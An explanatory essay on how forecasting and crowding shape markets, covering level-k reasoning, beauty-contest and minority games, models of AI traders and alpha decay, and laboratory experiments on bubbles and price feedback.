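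An investor who can infer a company's sales from public reports reacts less to a private tip about those sales, so the price reflects less of the tip. In the simulations, wider adoption of better forecasting made the price more helpful to an observer with a simple forecasting model and less helpful to one with an advanced model. Shimao found a related difference in real data on 58,807 quarterly earnings results, where adding the current share price, market value and latest monthly return reduced a simple model's forecast error by 0.60 per cent and a richer model's by 0.14 per cent. This supports the idea that prices already contain some of the richer model's analysis, but it does not show how much investors would earn by switching to the richer model.

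### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In Kyle's market, the informed traders' forecast stays correct however many of them act on it, but in other situations acting on a forecast makes it wrong. In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur described an example based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the bar is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult each other and know only how many went in previous weeks.

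Unless people randomise, no forecast that they all share and act on can be right, because they all go if it predicts an empty bar and all stay at home if it predicts a full one. Arthur simulated people who each had several rules, such as expecting last week's attendance or the average of the last four weeks, and followed whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance averaged about 60, but people kept switching rules. A rule could work only while a limited number of people followed it.

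The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the minority game in 1997. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Each player has a few strategies, which specify a choice for every possible record of recent winners, and uses the one that would have done best so far. Later simulations showed that when there are few possible records compared with the number of players, many players hold similar strategies and choose the same side, so fewer of them win than if they had all tossed coins. With two strategies each, players do best as a group when there are about a third as many possible records as players, which for 101 players means remembering about five rounds.

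Unlike Keynes's contest, which rewards players for agreeing with the crowd, the minority game rewards them for disagreeing with it. A trader often wants to do both, because she hopes to buy before others do and have them follow. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models traders who face a herd whose next orders are predictable. They can trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. If nothing outside the market anchors the price, trading against the herd is never profitable. Traders who learn from their profits can end up joining the herd, which reinforces the pattern that made their forecast profitable and makes the market stress more persistent.

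In *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, Yudkowsky (2009), who writes about AI and reasoning, informally stated the more usual view that widely known patterns disappear. Induction means expecting past patterns to continue. For example, someone who sees an unfamiliar coin land heads nine times in a row might put the chance of another head at ten-elevenths. Yudkowsky said that in finance, if everyone else had seen the flips too, the odds would probably be back to even.

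As an example, he said the Dow Jones index had tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, and that the pattern went away after people published it. He cited no source, and economists around 1980 documented the opposite pattern, called the weekend effect, in which prices tended to fall between Friday's close and Monday's.

In the comments, a reader called behemoth objected to the coin example because betting on a coin does not change the coin. A contract that pays $1 for heads should cost about 91 cents, and a buyer at that price should expect no profit even though heads is still likely. Yudkowsky added a postscript saying the coin was a humorous exaggeration. The corrected claim, which is narrower and easier to defend, is that an event can remain predictable after everyone has predicted it, but by then its price leaves nothing to gain from the prediction.

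Other readers questioned how general the principle is. One pointed out that an efficient price isn't always equally likely to rise or fall. The price of a risky bond, for example, will probably rise a little but may fall a lot. Another argued that a known pattern disappears only if someone can profit by trading it away, so the rough frequency of crashes might stay the same even if everybody knew it. A third thought that traders strengthen a trend when they first notice it, and that it breaks only later.

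Yudkowsky also suggested that buying pooled mortgages because defaults had been uncorrelated could make future defaults more correlated. A reader replied that the correlations had existed from the start and the models had missed them. If so, the losses came from a bad forecast rather than from too many people acting on a good one.

### Traders who learn only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) combines private information, level-k reasoning and crowding in one model. Human traders each receive a private signal about what an asset will pay. Some are "cursed", meaning they use their own signal correctly but ignore what the price reveals about other people's signals. These traders are level 0. The strategic traders also learn from the price and reason at level 1 or above. At an unlimited level, they are fully rational.

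The AI traders in the model receive no private signal and use reinforcement learning. Each one chooses a rule for how much to buy at every possible price, records the profit, and becomes more likely to choose rules that have done well, though it still tries the others occasionally.

Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AI traders learn the same rule even if they start with different rules and settings:

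amount bought = (expected value given the price − price)/γ

Here γ measures the cost of trading. A rational investor with no private information would use this rule too. The proof requires the programs to explore enough, gradually give less weight to new results, and not affect one another's rewards too strongly. Because the programs learn the same rule, they compete for the same profits, and the profit per AI trader falls towards zero as their number grows without limit.

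In this model, fully rational humans always earn more than the AI traders. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because these humans see the same price as the AI and also have a private signal, so they could copy the AI's rule and improve on it.

The comparison with cursed traders is less one-sided, since they have private information but ignore the information in prices. They beat the AI when noise trading is heavy, because prices then contain little information. In the numerical example, 30 per cent of traders are cursed, 30 per cent are strategic and 40 per cent are AI, and the asset's value has a standard deviation of 1. The theorems imply that cursed traders win whenever the standard deviation of noise trading is above 0.3. Below 0.15, the AI wins if the humans' signals are moderately accurate. If the signals are very accurate, the cursed traders' advantage is too large, and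 if they are very inaccurate, the AI can learn little from prices. Between 0.15 and 0.3, the theorems do not determine who wins.

These comparisons depend heavily on the assumption that AI sees only prices. Dou and colleagues made this assumption to study the ability to learn from trading separately from any advantage in information. Real AI systems can also read company filings and news, and a human trader may use one herself. If the AI in the model had a private signal as good as the human's, the argument that the best human must win would no longer hold. The crowding result depends less on this assumption, because similar systems can still compete away each other's profits when they learn from documents as well as prices.

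### Opponents that humans cannot predict

The strategic humans in that model can anticipate what the AI will infer from prices, so they hold back their trades. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) considers a future in which people could not do this. Under what he calls asymmetric understanding, an AI agent can anticipate how people will respond, while their best account of the agent misleads them.

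In Brunnermeier's scenario, humans lack the concepts they would need to interpret the AI's decisions. This asymmetry goes further than private information, because a trader who hasn't seen a sales report could still understand it. He gives the example of a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo program made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators first took it for a mistake, and the asymmetry over that move disappeared only when they later understood why it was strong.

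Brunnermeier also distinguishes his idea from level-k reasoning. Players at different levels all understand the game, so a level-2 player could follow a level-3 opponent's reasoning if someone explained it. More steps of reasoning would not help a person whose whole picture of the opponent was wrong.

Brunnermeier argues that this would make prices harder to read. To infer information from a price, an investor needs some idea of how other traders' information affects it. If people could not explain why a price had moved, they would be less willing to trade against the move, and some might leave the market. He presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, but thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. He doesn't calculate how much the AI traders would earn.

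Even an AI that could predict people very well would have to compete with other AI systems. If several systems predicted people in the same way, they would share the gain, as Kyle's informed traders do. Profits in Kyle's market are also proportional to the volatility of noise trading, so the total gain would shrink if the losing traders left. AI systems that discovered different things would compete less with each other.

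### How fast a signal might wear out

The models so far show that crowding reduces profits, but not how quickly. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, attempt to put a time on it. Alpha is another name for a trading advantage, the expected return above what the risk taken would earn. They define a signal's half-life as the time it takes to lose half its strength:

half-life = ln 2/(θ + δ)

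In Meng and Chen's model, θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI trading, and δ is the extra decay that AI trading causes. δ depends on how many institutions use AI, how similar their signals are, how strongly they trade and how much their orders move prices. Meng and Chen also assume that trading on a signal damages the data used to train the next generation of forecasts.

They set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. With 70 per cent of institutions using AI and a correlation of 0.6 between their signals, the half-life falls to about 18 months. That implies a δ of about 0.027 a month, so AI trading accounts for roughly two-thirds of the decay.

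These figures come from a calibrated model and do not measure how long real signals last. Meng and Chen chose the main inputs from other research and from estimates of AI use, and their results depend on those choices. They report a 42 per cent increase in the similarity of institutional portfolios between 2013 and 2024, but the portfolios are simulated, with settings matched to patterns in US regulatory filings. They also describe the formula inconsistently. They call the half-life convex in AI adoption, which means each further adopter shortens it by less than the one before, but also write that each shortens it at an increasing rate.

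### Would a far better forecaster keep earning?

The economist Robert Shiller considered the extreme case in the World Economic Forum's *What is the financial singularity, and will it ever happen?* (2015), imagining a future "financial singularity" in which computers price every asset correctly and no strategy has a trading advantage. Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox would matter less then, because computers might be cheap enough to run on tiny profits. But Shiller thought real markets were far from this point. In his view, prices respond to stories about new eras and coming depressions, and every investor has to take into account the people who believe them. He also suggested that Warren Buffett's real skill may be knowing when to abandon one method and invent another, which a program that copied his past trades would miss.

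The finance writer Byrne Hobart gives a different reason to doubt that AI could easily "solve" the market. In Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, he imagines a large, careless seller whose orders usually push a share's price down 1 per cent in a day before it partly recovers. A trader who spots the selling buys when the price is down half a per cent, and the fall stops there. Anyone who studies the data later sees only a small dip and may conclude that such selling hardly matters. Hobart argues that a forecaster trying to find every opportunity would have to work out how the market would have behaved if a thousand other traders had not traded.

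Traders also have a reason to hide what they know by trading less. Hobart compares two ways of trading on a signal. The first earns $1 million a year, with a 50 per cent chance each year that someone copies it. The second trades less and earns $500,000 a year, with a 20 per cent chance of being copied. If copying ends the profit, the first lasts two years on average and earns $2 million in total, while the second lasts five years and earns $2.5 million.

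In *Hollywood Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe trading as using up knowledge. A fund that learns good news about a company buys its shares, which raises the price until the fund can no longer profit from the news. But they stress that a price is efficient only relative to someone's abilities. A person may be unable to predict any of the market's errors while a more capable forecaster can, just as the chess program Stockfish can find mistakes in Magnus Carlsen's play that almost no human would see. They do not say whether a superintelligent AI would keep making money from trading. Under their argument, it could find errors that nobody else can see, although its trading would remove each one.

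Kyle's one-round market limits the gain from better forecasting. A lone trader whose signal explains half the variance in a share's value expects to earn 0.35, and perfect knowledge raises that only to 0.5. She could earn 0.5 again, in this share or others, whenever new information arrived that she alone understood. If three equally good forecasters joined her, she would earn 0.1 a round, even with perfect forecasts.

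## Experiments with people: guessing numbers

How many steps ahead a player should reason depends on how many steps the others take. Economists cannot derive that number from theory, so they have tried to measure it by running the number game with thousands of people, including students, chief executives, professional investors and newspaper readers.

### Four rounds in a classroom

Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 students each. The students sat far apart and wrote their numbers on cards. Nagel then put all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard, and the same group played again, for four rounds in total. The winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) and the others got nothing. Four sessions used the familiar target of two-thirds of the average and three used half the average. The other three used four-thirds, so that reasoning step by step from 50 leads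 up to 100 instead of down to 0.

First-round guesses averaged 36.7 with a multiplier of two-thirds, 27.1 with a half and 60.1 with four-thirds. Players responded to the rules, but their guesses were far from the equilibrium. With the two lower multipliers, nobody chose 0 in the first round and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. Almost half the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and few fell between them. In the two-thirds game, these clusters ran from 30 to 37 and from 20 to 25. About one player in ten chose a number above 67, although such a guess can never do better than a guess of 66.7.

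Guesses then fell from round to round. In one of the two-thirds sessions, the average dropped from 36.4 to 26.5, then to 16.7 and 8.7. By the fourth round, the four groups averaged between 3.2 and 16.7, though only one of the 67 players had guessed below 1.

Nagel found little sign that the players were learning to think further ahead. If we count steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps was the most common depth in every round, and fewer than one player in ten went beyond three. The guesses fell mainly because the starting point fell. Nagel thought a simpler rule explained the changes better. A player whose guess had been too high relative to the last average cut further below the average next time, and a player who had gone too low cut less. About 73 per cent of the adjustments by players who had won nothing fitted this rule.

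*Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"* (Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, 1998) illustrates the game with developers building resorts along a thin country that runs north to south, with its natural attractions at the northern tip. The airport will go at the average location of the resorts and attractions, and whoever builds closest to it earns a bonus. Each developer therefore wants to build a little further north than the others.

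Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report experiments in which groups of seven played with several multipliers. Guesses averaged 38.9 when the multiplier was 0.7, and 150.0 when it was 1.3 and the equilibrium was 200, the top of the range. One step of reasoning from a starting point of 150 would have taken players to 195, so as a group they showed no strategic reasoning, although they learned quickly with practice. A person's depth of reasoning in one version of the game is therefore a poor guide to their depth in another.

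### Newspaper readers and game theorists

In 1997, readers of three publications played for larger prizes and had a week or two to think. Thaler ran a contest in the *Financial Times*, and a separate team ran one in the Spanish business daily *Expansión* at about the same time. The German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* followed a few months later. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared the results in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*. In the Chicago Booth essay, Thaler describes a 2015 repeat in the *Financial Times*.

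| Contest | Entries | Average | Winning number | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times*, 1997 | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 | Two business-class tickets from London to New York or Chicago |
| *Expansión*, 1997 | 3,696 | 25.5 | 16.99 | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) |
| *Spektrum*, 1997 | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 | 1,000 Deutschmarks (about $600) |
| *Financial Times*, 2015 | 583 | 17.3 | 12 | A travel bag and a signed book |

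(Thaler gives the number of entries in 1997 as 1,382, and the reason for the difference is unclear.)

Guesses in all three 1997 contests peaked near 33, near 22 and at the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues then estimated how many people were at each level in groups with different backgrounds. They treated level-0 guesses as evenly spread from 0 to 100 and fitted a bell curve to each of the other levels. They fixed the centre of the curve for guesses near equilibrium at 1 and estimated the other centres from the data. With all groups combined, the estimated centres were 33.5, 22.6 and 13.5, close to the 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 that level-k reasoning predicts.

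| Group | People | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Economists and game-theory students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

The peaks were at similar numbers in every group, but the number of people at each peak varied widely. Training and time to reply probably explain part of the difference. When undergraduates with little knowledge of game theory had a week to reply, about 7 per cent chose the equilibrium. Newspaper readers also chose whether to enter, so they may have been unusually fond of puzzles. The instructions in the *Financial Times* included an example in which 20 won, which could have drawn its readers towards low numbers.

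Some readers who entered higher numbers understood the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 *Spektrum* entrants whose comments explained why the reasoning leads to 0, and only 21 of them had entered a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 entered higher numbers, usually below 10, because they doubted that everyone else would reason that far. They were right to go higher, but most of their guesses were still far too low, since the winning number was 14.7.

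### What depth pays

The target is two-thirds of the average, so it is always exactly one step below the average guess. In Nagel's first rounds the average was about 36, which puts the target at 24. The *Financial Times* average of 18.9 puts it at 12.6. The distance between each level's guess and the target was as follows:

| Guess | Missed by, if the average is 36 | Missed by, if the average is 18.9 |
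|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (50) | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| Level 1 (33.3) | 9.3 | 20.7 |
| Level 2 (22.2) | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Level 3 (14.8) | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Level 4 (9.9) | 14.1 | 2.7 |
| Level 5 (6.6) | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| Equilibrium (0) | 24.0 | 12.6 |

Level 2 does best against the students, and level 3 does best against the newspaper readers. Against the students, a level-5 player does worse than a level-1 player. Guessing 0 would not win even against the game theorists. Camerer and colleagues report an average guess of 19.1 for 136 of them, which puts the target at 12.7.

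The best depth of reasoning can also fall from one round to the next. In one of Nagel's sessions with a multiplier of a half, the average fell to 3.8 in the third round and then rose to 13.0 in the fourth, because a few people chose high numbers. The target was then 6.5, but the median guess was 0.57, so at least half the group had followed the downward trend too far.

Finding out what others will do can work better than thinking harder. Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. One reader ran an online trial with 150 people, in which the winning number was 14.81. He entered 14.2 in the magazine's contest and narrowly missed the winning number of 14.7.

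Even a good forecast was unlikely to win, though. About 380 people, or 14 per cent of the *Spektrum* entrants, guessed within 3 of the target, and they were competing for one prize.

### Playing against a mixture

Camerer and colleagues proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player expects a mixture of lower levels instead of assuming, as in the plain level-k model, that everyone is one step behind her. They assume that she knows the relative numbers at those levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

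f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps in the population. A level-k player believes that the share of other players at a lower level h is

f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

If τ is 1.5, 22 per cent of players are at level 0 and 33 per cent at level 1. A level-2 player assumes the others are all at level 0 or 1, in the same ratio, which makes 40 per cent level 0 and 60 per cent level 1. She expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. Level-3 players guess 23.9 and level-4 players guess 22.8. The average guess across all players is 33.5, so the target is 22.3.

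In this model, a player who thinks further ahead never overshoots. A level-1 player misses the target by 11.0, a level-2 player by 4.3, a level-3 player by 1.6 and a level-4 player by 0.5. A player who took a hundred steps would guess almost exactly right. Deep reasoners do badly in the plain model because they have a wrong belief about the other players. When that belief is roughly right, extra steps do no harm, but each improves the guess by less than the one before.

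Clever people may overestimate how many steps others think if they mostly meet other clever people. *The Architecture of Illusion* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) adds this bias to the cognitive hierarchy model. In its formula, if each level is half as visible as the one above it, a very deep thinker in a population that averages 1.5 steps behaves as if the average were 3. If everyone has the same bias, she guesses about 16 when the target is about 22. This result is theoretical, but it suggests one reason why so many game theorists choose 0.

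Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guesses. The median was 1.30 and the mean 1.61, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for predicting behaviour in new games. The estimate was 1.0 for 20 chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for 26 portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The portfolio managers' average guess was 24.3, close to that of the newspaper readers. These estimates are rough because the groups were so small, and plausible values for the managers range from 2.0 to 3.7.

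The model fits the averages almost perfectly only because Camerer and colleagues chose τ to match them, so the rest of the distribution is a better test. For the newspaper contests, the model predicts that the most common guess will be 24, but it was 1. The guesses were also nearly twice as spread out as the model predicts. No value of τ can produce both a large group near 33 and another at the equilibrium.

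### Why people stop

Someone may stop after two steps because she can't see a third, doesn't want to make the effort, or sees the third step but expects the others to miss it. Her guess is the same in each case.

Two-player games help to separate these explanations, because a guess of 0 then cannot lose, whatever the opponent does. When Camerer and colleagues ran the two-player game with 24 students from Pasadena City College, the average guess was 54.2. Those students had not worked out the game, and doubts about their opponents cannot explain their guesses. At Caltech, whose students are unusually mathematical, the average was 21.7 and the most common guess was 0.

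Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model people as choosing how much to reason, as if they weighed the effort of each further step of reasoning against what it might earn them. The effort depends on the person's ability, and the benefit depends on the payoffs in the game. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* describes the benefit as essentially the largest improvement in payoff that the extra step could bring.

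The 11–20 game shows how this works. Two players each ask for an amount of money between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than her opponent also gets a bonus of 20. The natural starting point is 20, so a level 1 player asks for 19, a level 2 player asks for 18, and so on. Each further step of reasoning gives up 1 for a chance to win 20, so it can raise the payoff by at most 19. A player who finds the third step as unpleasant as losing 30 will stop at the second. If the bonus rises to 80, the third step could gain her 79, so she will take it.

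A player may be able to reason further than her choice shows. If she can manage five steps of reasoning but thinks her opponent will ask for 20, she should ask for 19. Alaoui and Penta tested both parts of the theory by varying the payoffs, the opponents people faced and what they believed about their opponents' beliefs. The results supported the theory, and existing models of reasoning in games could not account for them.

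Some evidence from the number game also suggests that people reason further when the stakes are higher. In a version with an equilibrium of 72, Camerer and colleagues compared groups playing for $1 per person in each round with groups playing for $4. The estimate of τ was roughly twice as high at the higher stakes, though only 14 people played for them. If stakes matter this much, estimates from games with small prizes may understate how far professional traders reason when millions are at risk.

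Financial professionals also seem to reason further than students in the 11–20 game. Acikgoz, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game*, found that the professionals chose lower numbers, even though both groups scored similarly on a test of whether people check their first intuitive answer. The difference may therefore come more from the professionals' experience, or from what they expected of their opponents, than from checking their intuitions.

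### Can a number reveal the reasoning behind it?

A player who writes down 33 may have reasoned one step from 50, or may just like the number. In 2014, Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski published a method for getting players to explain their choices. They paired players into teams that shared their winnings. Before a team decided, each member sent the other a suggested number and a message arguing for it. The message was the only way to influence the partner, so players had a reason to explain their reasoning.

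In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 72 students at the University of Virginia. Research assistants read the messages without seeing the suggested numbers and judged how each student had reasoned. Suggestions averaged 36.6, well below the 43.9 in the original experiment but almost the same as the 36.7 Nagel found three decades earlier.

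The messages partly support the assumption that people start from 50. Thirty-five students' messages revealed what they expected from players who don't think strategically. They expected 57.6 on average, and 13 of them said exactly 50. The original experiment found an average of 55.3. One step of reasoning takes two-thirds of the starting number, which gives 38.4 from 57.6 but 33.3 from 50, so an observer who assumes that everybody starts at 50 will misjudge some people's depth of reasoning. The 11 students whom the assistants classified as level 0 suggested 49.8 on average. This was lower than others expected of such players, but the difference was not statistically significant.

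Wang and colleagues got a different result when they applied the method to a rearranged version of the 11–20 game. The amounts appear in a row of boxes, with 19 at the far left, falling to 11, and then 20 at the far right. A player wins the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of her opponent's. If reasoning starts from 20, level 1 should choose 11, level 2 should choose 12, and only a level-9 player should choose 19. But most people chose 19 or 20. The assistants classified 31 of the 72 students as level 0, and of these, 12 chose 20 and 8 chose 19, a choice that on its own would suggest level-9 reasoning.

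Results also depend on the design of the number game. In *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) removed the upper and lower limits on guesses, which took away the obvious midpoint, and gave players related signals that could help them coordinate. Choices came closer to equilibrium than in the standard game.

### Adding a value, but still no price

Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, added an unknown value to the guessing by adapting the Morris and Shin model. Players chose a number and earned

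2000 − (1 − r)(choice − value)² − r(choice − λ × average of the others)²

with a minimum of zero. As before, r is the importance of matching other people, while λ plays the part of the two-thirds in the number game. Each player saw two signals about the value. In some treatments everyone saw both, and in others one of the two was private.

Level-k reasoning predicted choices well only when both signals were public and r was high, the conditions closest to the original number game. When players had private information, few of them followed any level, even if matching the others was important. Those who did in the early rounds often stopped or dropped to a lower level later. With private signals, a player has to estimate what the others have seen before she can work out what they will do. Real investors face this harder problem, so share prices are unlikely to show patterns closely matching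 the neat peaks at 33 and 22.

The players also gave the public signal less weight than they would in equilibrium. Limited reasoning would produce this result. In the earlier example with r = 3/4, the public signal was 100 and choices averaged 104 in equilibrium. Choices would average 106.3 if everybody stopped at level 1, and 104.8 if everybody stopped at level 2. People who think fewer steps ahead rely more on their own information, so inaccurate public news does less harm than Morris and Shin calculated.

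Nobody could trade in any of these games, which limits what they can show about markets. Every guess has the same weight in the average, but confident or rich investors can buy more shares than others. Investors can also see the current price before acting, and can stay out if they don't understand the market. In the *Expansión* contest, one entrant apparently emailed people asking them to enter 100, hoping to raise the average and win with a high number. Entering 100 was free, but anyone trying to push up a share price in the same way would have to pay for the shares, and other traders could profit by selling to him.

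## Experiments with people: forecasting prices and trading

Unlike the guessing games, laboratory markets have a price. In the simplest kind, people only forecast, and a computer trades on their forecasts, which produces the price they are trying to predict. In another kind, people trade for themselves and keep the profits. Both kinds often produce prices far from fundamental value. The cause is harder to identify, because someone who misunderstands the asset and someone who understands it but doubts that others do may pay the same high price.

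### A price made of forecasts

In *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005) asked each member of a group of six to advise an imaginary pension fund by forecasting a share's price for 50 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 3 per period and a bank account paid 5 per cent interest, so the share's fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60. Participants knew both figures and could have calculated this value. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the other participants' forecasts or the formula for the price.

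The same team used a simpler formula in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008):

price today = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3)/1.05

A fund that buys today receives the dividend and tomorrow's price, and dividing by 1.05 leaves it with the same return as the bank. Participants earned points for accuracy:

points = 1300 − (1300/49) × (forecast − price)²

The minimum was zero, so a forecast that missed by more than 7 earned nothing. A perfect forecast was worth about half a euro.

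If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 80 in every period, the price is 83/1.05 = 79.05. They have overvalued the share by a third, but each misses the price by less than 1 and earns 1,276 of the possible 1,300 points. If one of the six forecasts 60 while the others stay at 80, the price is 75.9. That person has the value right but misses the price by 15.9 and earns nothing, while the others still earn about 850 points each.

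The formula puts about 95 per cent of the weight on the forecasts and 5 per cent on the fundamental value, so four steps of level-k reasoning lower a player's forecast only from 80 to 76.5.

### How often bubbles formed

The 2005 experiment included computer traders that always expected the price to return to 60. Their influence grew as the price moved further from 60, up to a quarter of the total. Participants could not forecast above 100. According to *The Heterogeneous Expectations Hypothesis* (Hommes, 2010), the price moved slowly towards 60 in two groups, kept oscillating in two others, and oscillated less and less in another two. A seventh group was hard to classify. People in the same group soon made similar forecasts, often well away from 60, although they could not communicate.

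The 2008 experiment removed the computer traders and raised the limit on forecasts to 1,000, which participants discovered only if they tried to exceed it. Bubbles formed in five of the six groups, and prices reached up to fifteen times the fundamental value. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same market with AI models, reports that the average price across all six human groups was 240 per cent above fundamental value. It also reports that the human groups' bubbles took about 16 periods to grow and then lost half their height in about three.

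A bubble can occur in this market even if everyone forecasts perfectly. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5 per cent each period, it will, and they will all be right. But such a bubble starting at 70 would reach only about 175 after 50 periods. Saxena and colleagues report that four of the five human bubbles grew faster than this by a statistically significant margin, which suggests that people were extrapolating recent price rises.

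Bubbles might form in groups of six because one or two odd forecasts have so much influence. In larger groups, mistakes in opposite directions should cancel out. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* by running the market with groups of 21 to 32 people. Six of the seven markets still had large bubbles, and in most of them the first peak came between periods 13 and 16, compared with periods 22 to 38 in the small groups.

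Bao and colleagues split the average squared forecast error into two parts, the spread of individual forecasts around the group's average and the distance between that average and the price. In the markets with large bubbles, the second part made up 56 to 69 per cent of the total, so most of the error was shared, and adding more people who make the same mistake would not cancel it. Before seeing any prices, 132 of the 182 participants forecast a higher price for the second period than for the first.

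Following the crowd earned participants little in these markets. Those in the six unstable groups made between nothing and €3.60, out of a possible €25, and Bao and colleagues gave everyone an extra €15 afterwards. Participants broadly agreed on the direction of the price but misjudged how fast it would move and when it would turn. The payment rule also stopped guiding them once prices moved quickly, because a forecast that missed by 8 earned the same as one that missed by 800. The first crashes usually began when forecasts reached the hidden limit, so the experiment offers little evidence about what ends a bubble in a real market.

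### When high forecasts lower the price

In some markets, higher forecasts lead to lower prices. If farmers expect wheat to be expensive next year, they plant more of it, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Economists call this negative feedback. Share prices tend to move towards forecasts, which economists call positive feedback.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two. An early draft, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), puts the number of participants at 78, in 13 markets of six. Apart from small random shocks, the price rules were:

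positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21)(average forecast − 60)

negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21)(average forecast − 60)

Both markets have an equilibrium of 60 and respond equally strongly to forecasts. If the average forecast is 80, the price is 79 under positive feedback and 41 under negative feedback. People who forecast 80 are nearly right under positive feedback but wrong by 39 under negative feedback, so people in the negative-feedback market have a much stronger reason to change their forecasts.

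In a typical negative-feedback group, the price settled close to 60 within about ten periods. People in a typical positive-feedback group agreed within two or three periods, but on the wrong price, and the price then swung slowly around 60. Hommes notes that the slower agreement under negative feedback helps prices reach equilibrium. Someone in those markets who expects the crowd to forecast too high does best by forecasting low, so errors tend to offset each other, much as the minority game rewards players for leaving the crowded side.

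Negative feedback prevented long periods of overpricing in these experiments, but it could leave prices volatile. Hommes also describes commodity markets in which supply reacted very strongly to forecasts. Prices in those markets averaged close to the equilibrium, but after 50 periods they still fluctuated widely and participants still disagreed.

### Switching to whatever worked lately

Hommes and the economist Mikhail Anufriev tried to explain these different outcomes with a single model. In their heuristic switching model, people choose from four simple forecasting rules and tend to switch to those that have recently been accurate. The table applies each rule to a share whose price has just risen from 70 to 80, when the person's previous forecast was 70 and all past prices average 65.

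| Rule | How it forecasts | Forecast | Price if everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 65% of the last price plus 35% of the previous forecast | 76.5 | 75.7 |
| Weak trend | Last price plus 0.4 times the last change | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Strong trend | Last price plus 1.3 times the last change | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| Anchor and adjust | Midpoint of the last price and the average past price, plus the last change | 82.5 | 81.4 |

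The next price depends on which rules are popular. The rise ends at once if everyone forecasts adaptively, but the price jumps by another 11.4 if everyone follows the strong-trend rule. A strong-trend forecast is then close to the price, which gives more people a reason to adopt the rule.

Each rule has a score:

score = −(latest error)² + 0.7 × previous score

In each period, a tenth of the people reconsider their choice, and the share of this group choosing a rule is proportional to e^(0.4 × score). If one rule scores −1 and another −4, about 3.3 times as many of them choose the first as the second.

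With the same settings, the model produces different outcomes under negative and positive feedback. In Hommes's simulations of negative feedback, more than 90 per cent of forecasters use the adaptive rule within 20 periods, and the price settles. Under positive feedback, more than 75 per cent use the strong-trend rule after 15 periods, but its share later falls because it overshoots when the price turns.

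The rules succeed partly because Anufriev and Hommes based them on forecasts from the same family of experiments and found the settings by trial and error. In many of their comparisons, the rules also predict only one period ahead from actual past prices, which makes a smooth curve easier to follow. Hommes reports, though, that small changes to the settings make little difference.

The model also shows that a bubble can form without anyone holding higher-order beliefs, because a trend follower can add to it without thinking about the other forecasters. Some participants probably did think about the others. Saxena and colleagues mention one participant in the 2005 experiment who forecast the fundamental value for four periods and then switched to following the trend. This participant had apparently worked out the value and found that it didn't help to predict the others' forecasts. But the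 design makes it impossible to tell how many participants reasoned this way and how many never calculated the value.

### When people trade for themselves

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the best-known trading experiment in 1988. In one common version of their design, a share lasts 15 periods and pays a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 each period, with equal probability. The average dividend is 24, so the share is worth 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and loses 24 each period until it expires worthless. Participants receive a table of these values and trade with each other for real money.

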